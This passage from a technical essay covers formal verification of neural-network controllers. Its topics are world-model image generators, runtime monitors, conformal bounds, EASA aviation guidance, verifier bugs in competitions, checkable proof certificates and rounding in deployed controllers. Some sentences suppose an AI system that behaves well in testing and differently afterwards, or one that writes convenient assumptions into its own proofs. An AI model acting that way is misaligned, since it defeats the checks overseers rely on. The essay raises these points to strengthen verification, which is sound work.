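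They also built a different generator, which they call a world model. Its latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions. The table gives their results for 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed. Structural similarity measures how well a generator reproduces the layout of camera images outside its training data, and identical images score 1.

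| Generator | Parameters | Structural similarity | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 | – | – | – |
| Colour world model | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The colour GAN was too large for the verifier to process. The only complete result is therefore for the generator with the least faithful images, which have about the right brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The program had not yet reached most of the world model's undecided cells. The violations also depend on the generator, so a real car might stop in time in some of the cells with violations.

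For the colour results, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates distance from the image with one that is less accurate but much easier to verify. Its average error is 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the original. In about ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with the original.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent variables, so that each state has one image. Training penalises errors in the controller's action as well as in the pixels. The reachable sets are between 2 and 637 times smaller than those computed with a GAN. Part of this reduction probably comes from the model covering fewer images, since it cannot represent the same position in two kinds of light.

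All these generators learned from simulated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to a camera. A better generator makes the proof more relevant to the real system, but how much more has to be measured.

### Margins, monitors and fallbacks

An engineer can weaken the assumptions by adding a margin. In the small loop, the solver still returns UNSAT when the query lets the growth factor take a different value between 1.15 and 1.25 at every step. With a factor of exactly 1.2, the set |x| ≤ 2 also tolerates a disturbance of 0.1 per step. Raising the factor to 1.25 adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 at the edge of the set, so the set can't tolerate any further disturbance from wind. A larger margin requires a stronger motor or a smaller operating range, and only measurements can show whether the margin is large enough.

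A runtime monitor checks the assumptions while the system operates. ModelPlex, which also supplies the network contracts in VerSAILLE, derives such monitors from the safety proof. The monitor is a formula that relates the state before a step to the state after it, and it is true only if the model allows that change. For the small loop with its margin of 0.1, a monitor could test whether

|x' − (1.2x + u)| ≤ 0.1.

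As long as every step passes this test, a state that starts within |x| ≤ 2 stays there, whatever equations the real plant follows. If the true factor is 1.3, the discrepancy is 0.1 times the lean, so the monitor raises no alarm for leans up to 1 but does raise one at 1.5.

The monitor raises an alarm only after the step. If the pole was at x = 2, it has by then reached 2.1, outside the proved set, and a fallback controller has to take over. A spare motor that can push with a force of 1 would bring it back to 1.3 × 2.1 − 1 = 1.73. But if a gust can throw the pole from 2 to 3.5 in one step, the monitor only records the failure. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model; without one, the fallback controller can try to recover but may fail.

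Monitors can also reject safe systems. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it fell from. To keep the example simple, the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so it violates the monitor on its first bounce, even though the lost speed only makes it bounce lower. A looser model would avoid the false alarm but need a new proof.

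Sensor error can make the monitor raise an alarm even if the plant obeyed its equations exactly. If each reading of the small loop can be off by 0.05, the measured discrepancy can be off by 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state the sensors reveal only in part.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) translated the monitors into machine code with a chain of proofs and tested the result on robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment matches the model, and the monitors check this during operation.

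The fallback needs a safety proof too, and that proof also depends on a model. The fallback must work from every state where an alarm can occur. A car can usually brake to a standstill, but an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. Even with a sound fallback, every false alarm interrupts the network's task.

### Guarantees with a probability

If nobody can state a firm limit on the model's error, an engineer can estimate one from data, commonly with conformal prediction. Suppose the engineer records 999 runs of the real system and notes the largest gap between model and reality in each. The 990th smallest of these gaps becomes the assumed limit. If the next run takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, its gap has at least a 99% probability of staying within the limit. A reachable-set tool can then use the limit as a disturbance bound.

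The 99% is an average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for the data set actually collected. It fits a model to measurements, bounds the model's prediction error in this way and computes the reachable sets with zonotopes. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction to perception, with error bounds that vary with the state.

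The method needs no equations for the camera or the wind, but the result is no longer a guarantee for every run. If a limit holds with 99% probability, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could exceed it on 100 of them. Exceeding the limit doesn't always cause an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out on those trips. Reducing the probability of exceeding the limit to one in a million requires more data, at least 999,999 recorded runs.

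The probability also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Summer data does not support a guarantee for an icy runway. An adversary can create conditions missing from the data, so these methods lack the worst-case protection that an SMT proof offers within its model.

The same trade-off arises when verifying a network alone. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the conformal mode of the verification tool NNV handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

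### The operational design domain

Engineers and regulators use an operational design domain to describe the conditions that a system must handle. For the taxiing aircraft, it might list the runways, the range of speeds, daylight and a minimum visibility. The system's approval applies only under these conditions. In a safety case, the domain plays the same role as the "if" part of a proof.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the part that contains the learned component. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the specifications are a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and should later allow AI in further areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations reports in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial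 Intelligence for Aviation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area.

In June 2026 the agency also published a proposed third issue of its guidance. In a summary for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. An applicant should explain:

- what the system must not be used for
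- whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases
- how the training data represents the domain
- how the operator will detect degraded performance, changed data and unexpected behaviour after deployment

The summary does not require a formal proof. A proof could supply part of the evidence about the network, and a runtime monitor could partly answer the last question, but neither would establish whether the declared domain matches the conditions aircraft encounter.

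Someone also has to translate "daylight" into ranges of pixel values or latent variables before a solver can use it, and any condition lost in that translation is missing from the proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component.

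### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors argue for extending this kind of proof from controllers to AI systems in general. Their proposal combines a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the small loop, these three components are the equation x' = 1.2x + u, the condition |x| ≤ 3 and the SMT solver.

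The proposal is attractive because testing may miss the dangerous input for a general AI system, just as it may for a controller. A more capable system could also behave well during testing and differently afterwards. A proof over all inputs would cover both problems, provided that the world model and the specification were correct.

One objection is that nobody knows how to write such a world model. The plants in the closed-loop competition have about a dozen state variables, and modelling a camera's view of a single runway already requires a generator whose images have not been proven to match reality. A system that writes software or advises people acts through computer networks, markets and human decisions, for which there are no reliable equations. Optimisation makes the problem worse. A system that searches for the best plan that passes the check will tend to find plans that exploit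 the model's errors, because those plans look better in the model than they are.

Harm is also hard to specify. A collision can be defined by distance, but whether advice harms someone depends on what the person wants, knows and later does. Even narrow specifications can be wrong, as when one of the ten ACAS Xu properties turned out to forbid acceptable behaviour.

The proposal by Dalrymple and co-authors partly addresses this. Their world model has to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and where it is uncertain it should err on the side of including too much. They also allow a set or a probability distribution of world models, and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

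Verifying a system against a model of its environment works well for a narrow task. To show that a laboratory robot never exceeds a certain force, an engineer needs to model only the arm. The method works less well for a general assistant. A cautious model of human readers would have to include the possibility that somebody might misuse almost any text, so the verifier could approve almost nothing.

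Another reply is to move as much as possible out of the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority and describes a way to convert part of what a network has learned into verified code. It compares this to a physicist who can program a rocket's steering algorithm but not the way they recognise their own mother. Abilities that nobody can write down as code would therefore be lost. The document also describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

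A third approach is to learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build models that a verifier can analyse, and should refine them while interacting with their environment. It cites earlier work on measuring a learned model's error. But these measurements rely on experience, so they have the same limits as the conformal methods when conditions change or an adversary chooses them.

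The replies make a good case when the system has a limited task and well-understood physics, and the proofs described so far are early examples of verifying such systems. For general AI systems, neither the world model nor the specification exists yet, and a more powerful verifier would not provide them.

### Proofs written by AI

AI can do part of the proving, and language models already propose safety certificates for solvers to check, as in *LLM2Cert*. If an AI system needs only an afternoon to write a proof like the one about the antibiotic controller, engineers will have time to add delay, wear and more varied behaviour by other agents to the model, and to redo the proof whenever the model changes.

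Making proofs easier to produce does not make the model accurate. Platzer illustrates this with a model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the model's file to "car" and runs the proof again, the prover still accepts it, but this does not make any car safer. An AI system could complete that proof in seconds, and a proof checker would confirm every step.

Automation can also hide the gap between the model and the real environment if an AI system writes both the model and the proof. The easiest way to prove that a car never crashes is to assume that its brakes always work and the road is always dry. A proof checker accepts these assumptions because they are part of the theorem. Someone who knows the brakes and the road still has to check the assumptions against measurements, and that work grows with the number of theorems.

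## Errors in the verifier and proofs that can be checked

Most verifiers return UNSAT without a proof that a checker could confirm step by step. The answer can be wrong because the verifier has a bug or rounded its numbers. Even a correct answer may not hold for the deployed controller, because its hardware also rounds.

### Rounded numbers

The theorems behind these solvers concern real numbers, but computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the 32-bit format about 7. Because of rounding, the order of addition can determine whether a sum exceeds a bound. In 64 bits, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds from left to right, and to 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first.

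A solver performs many such operations, each on the results of earlier ones. Reluplex can need millions of pivots for one query, and every pivot multiplies and divides the numbers in the tableau. Dividing by a very small number magnifies any existing error. Katz and colleagues used floating point anyway, because exact fractions usually make the computation at least ten times slower.

Katz and colleagues added a safeguard against rounding errors. After every 5,000 pivots, the program recomputes the basic variables from the original equations and adds up their differences from the values it has been using. If the total exceeds 0.000001, the program rebuilds the tableau from those equations. The rebuild takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so it accumulates less error. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. Katz and colleagues say the safeguard increases confidence in the answers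 but does not guarantee soundness. The rebuilt tableau contains rounding errors too, and an error below the threshold can still change the answer to a query when the property holds or fails by a tiny margin.

Tools based on bound propagation can remain sound despite rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds become slightly looser but still contain the exact value. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound in floating point on ordinary processors. This soundness covers only the verifier's own rounding errors, not those of the machine that later runs the network.

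Someone could also exploit these errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) cites several studies in which researchers built networks on which verifiers gave false assurances. An engineer who trains a controller is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a certifier can't rule out that a network from an outside supplier was built this way.

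### Wrong answers in the competitions

Bugs can have larger effects than rounding. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned UNSAT for every query in the vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver.

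The competition organisers penalise an UNSAT answer only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so the official counts can miss incorrect UNSAT answers. The table lists the incorrect results in the main track. In 2025, the organisers scored the competition under two rules.

| Tool | 2025, exact rule | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
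| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These counts include SAT answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, an error that could not lead to an unsafe controller being certified as safe. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. SobolBox infers its UNSAT answers from samples, and its developer calls them unsound. Most of the penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum in 2026 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers, which accounted for 86 and 54 respectively. The published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, so they give only an upper limit on the number of false proofs that other tools exposed.

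The two columns for 2025 differ because machines round differently. Under the exact rule, the organisers ran each counterexample on their own machine and accepted it only if the output violated the property there. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition a second time, this time also accepting outputs that missed the violation by at most 0.000001.

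Accepting more counterexamples meant rejecting more UNSAT answers. CORA's wrong results rose from 2 to 20, and its accepted UNSAT answers fell by the same number, from 926 to 908. NeuralSAT's wrong results rose from 5 to 17, and its accepted UNSAT answers fell by 12.

Some of the rejected answers may have been correct. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 1, and the largest possible output is 0.9999995. The property holds, but the tolerant rule would accept the input that produces this output as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the question, so two contradictory answers can both count as correct.

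For 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs. They ran each one with fixed software versions, and it could overturn another tool's UNSAT answer only if the output violated the property without any tolerance. A counterexample that fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earned full points but did not affect other tools' results. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but the reference run also rounds its numbers, so borderline cases still depend on the software. An engineer can avoid most borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter property than necessary, for example that an output stays below 0.999 when the limit is 1.

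### Queries with known answers

Tools that agree with one another can all be wrong, so some benchmarks use queries whose answers their designers know in advance.

The SAT ReLU benchmark, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, and half of them have a solution. The translation resembles the one used to prove that finding a violation is NP-complete.

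SoundnessBench tests verifiers on image-style classifiers with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The usual quick searches do not find these counterexamples, so a verifier has to attempt a proof. If it answers UNSAT for a query with a hidden counterexample, it has a fault. The original version has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also contains ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every property is false. Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

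The 2026 competition used both benchmarks, with a smaller SoundnessBench of 60 queries on two networks.

| Tool | SAT ReLU, right / wrong | SoundnessBench, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 100 / 0 | 59 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 / 0 | 53 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 / 0 | 27 / 8 |
| CORA | 99 / 1 | 14 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 89 / 0 | 21 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 / 14 | 11 / 0 |

PyRAT settled about a third of the SoundnessBench queries and made no mistakes. For a safety case, that is better than settling 59 queries and getting one wrong. The organisers still judge answers on this benchmark by comparing tools with each other, but they plan to explore scoring them against the known answers.

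Such tests can reveal a bug but cannot show that a verifier has none.

### A certificate for UNSAT

Proving the verifier's code correct would rule out errors in it, but Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms. Developers of general SMT solvers had the same problem and solved it by having the solver output a proof of each answer, which a much smaller program then checks.

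For linear constraints, the proof can be very short. Take

x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.

The last two constraints are the same as −x ≥ −1 and −y ≥ −1. Adding all three inequalities cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≥ 1. Any values that satisfied the constraints would also satisfy their sum, so no such values exist.

In other cases, the solver first has to multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers. The list of multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1, is called a Farkas certificate. Farkas's lemma states that every set of linear inequalities without a solution has such a certificate. Finding the multipliers can take a long simplex run, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

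A ReLU network is not linear, so the proof must also include the case splits. The proof is a tree in which every branching point is a split and every leaf has its own certificate. For the earlier query about whether the small controller's action u can reach −0.1 or more for x from 0.2 to 1, the solver needed one split, on the second ReLU, q.

| Part of the proof | Facts used | Result |
|---|---|---|
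| Before the split | p_b = x + 0.5 and x ≥ 0.2 | p_b ≥ 0.7, so p is active and u = −x + q_f |
| Leaf with q inactive | u + x = 0, u ≥ −0.1 and x ≥ 0.2 | 0 ≥ 0.1 |
| Leaf with q active | u + 0.5 = 0 and u ≥ −0.1 | 0 ≥ 0.4 |

The checker confirms each row and checks that the leaves cover both cases of q. This requires no information about how the solver chose the split or how many other approaches it tried first.

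### Marabou's proofs

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to get such proofs from a simplex-based solver. Every row of the tableau is a combination of the original equations, so the solver only has to record the coefficients of that combination. When a row implies that a variable cannot satisfy its bounds, those coefficients are the certificate for the leaf.

Bound tightening makes the proof harder to record. A search can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and each new bound may depend on earlier ones. Storing a separate proof for every bound would use too much memory, and many of the bounds never contribute to a contradiction. The method instead keeps two lists of coefficients per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each list specifies how to derive the bound directly from the bounds that the query and the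 splits impose. When a bound is tightened, a new list replaces the old one, so memory use does not grow with the number of tightenings.

Bounds that depend on a ReLU need an extra step, because adding up linear equations can't produce them. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The proof records the input's bound as a lemma, with a certificate for the output's bound and the rule used to derive one from the other.

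The proofs can become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for the first ACAS Xu property. If each leaf had one certificate, with one number for each of at least 300 equations, a proof with that many splits would contain more than 11 million numbers.

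*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten proofs by deleting lemmas they don't use. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, the program traces the bounds used in the certificate to the lemmas that produced them, then traces those lemmas back in the same way until it reaches the original constraints. A second step looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. If a leaf ends in 0 ≥ 0.4, the contradiction has a margin of 0.4, so it may still hold with the looser bound that remains when a lemma is removed.

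The best version of the program reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and the average checking time by 30% to 88%. It increased verification time by 7% to 20%. Because the deletions happen during the search, they also save memory before the proof is complete.

### Checking the checker

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that once a proof exists, the engineer has to trust only the checker, not the verifier. But Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou itself. It was written in C++, used floating-point numbers, and had not been proved correct, so it shared some of the solver's weaknesses.

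Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The checker computes with exact numbers, so it makes no rounding errors. They also proved in Imandra that whenever the checker accepts an UNSAT proof, the constraints have no solution. To do this, they first had to prove the part of Farkas's lemma that the checker relies on.

On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking. This extra time is acceptable for a final certification run, but less so for a designer who verifies a network after every round of training. The designer could run the check only on the finished network.

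*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification and proposes building such checkers into languages like Vehicle as a next step. The Rocq proof about the vancomycin controller still accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom. With a certified checker, the theorem would no longer depend on Marabou being correct, but it would still depend on the Vehicle compiler.

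*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a common certificate format for any solver, not just Marabou, with multipliers written as exact fractions. In this design, the verifier provides a certificate for each bound it derives, and the checker combines the certificates.

The solver may still use floating point to find the multipliers. Suppose rounding turns the multiplier for x ≤ 1 in the example above into 0.999. The sum is then 0.001x ≥ 1.001, which is still impossible because x is at most 1. With a larger error, the sum might no longer contradict the bounds, and the checker would reject the proof. Rounding in the solver can therefore leave the engineer without a valid proof, but it cannot make an exact checker accept a false one.

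NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues list them for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal. If the organisers required them, ACT would need a proof for each of its 200 UNSAT answers on the vision transformers.

### Controllers that round their numbers

A checked proof still describes a network that computes with exact numbers, whereas the controller in a car or aircraft rounds. It often rounds more coarsely than a desktop computer, because small chips run faster with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. Cutting a number off after k such digits changes it by less than 2^−k.

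An engineer can treat this rounding as a disturbance. In the small loop, cutting the action to four binary digits changes it by less than 1/16, or 0.0625. This is within the 0.1 margin of the set |x| ≤ 2, so four digits would be enough if no other step rounded.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends this idea to the safety proofs over unlimited time that combine differential dynamic logic with a network verifier. The title refers to a game in which Demon picks actions to try to keep the system safe, while Angel picks the errors and the behaviour of the environment.

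Some control envelopes can't guarantee safety, however small the errors are. One example is a robot that can only stand still or drive towards a wall. Once it reaches the wall, its only safe speed is 0, and an error that turns 0 into a tiny positive speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't prevent this, because the errors add up over time. If the robot can also reverse, it can withstand speed errors of up to half its top speed.

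The method has three steps:

1. A theorem prover checks that in every state of the invariant, the envelope allows some action that stays safe under every error up to a limit δ.
2. N3V, the verifier from the earlier work on control envelopes, checks the network with the error as an additional variable.
3. A program called Daisy chooses the number of digits for each variable so that the total rounding error stays below δ, and generates code for the chip.

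For a simple robot controller, the proof allowed an error of 0.25. Daisy could therefore use 17 bits or fewer per number instead of 32, which reduced the computation from 68 clock cycles to 30.

They also applied the method to two cruise-control networks and to the two vertical collision-avoidance networks that the earlier study had proved safe.

| Network | Check with exact numbers | Check with errors | Generating the code |
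|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration in a range | 2 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2.0 hours |
| Do not climb | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Do not descend | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The original envelope for the first network failed the first step. It counted a state as safe if braking at exactly full strength would prevent a crash, which left no room for error. The envelope had to be revised and proved again before the network could be checked.

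The other three networks choose from a fixed list of actions. Near a boundary between two actions, even the smallest rounding error can change the choice. The proof therefore has to show that wherever an error can change the choice, the new action is safe too.

For all four networks, the guarantee covers unlimited time and the code that Daisy generates, but the equations for the car or aircraft still use exact numbers. The same error limits can also cover inaccurate sensors and motors. The guarantees depend on Daisy's error bounds and N3V's answers being correct. N3V passes its linear queries to nnenum, one of the most penalized tools in the 2026 competition, so certificates for nnenum's UNSAT answers would make these guarantees stronger.
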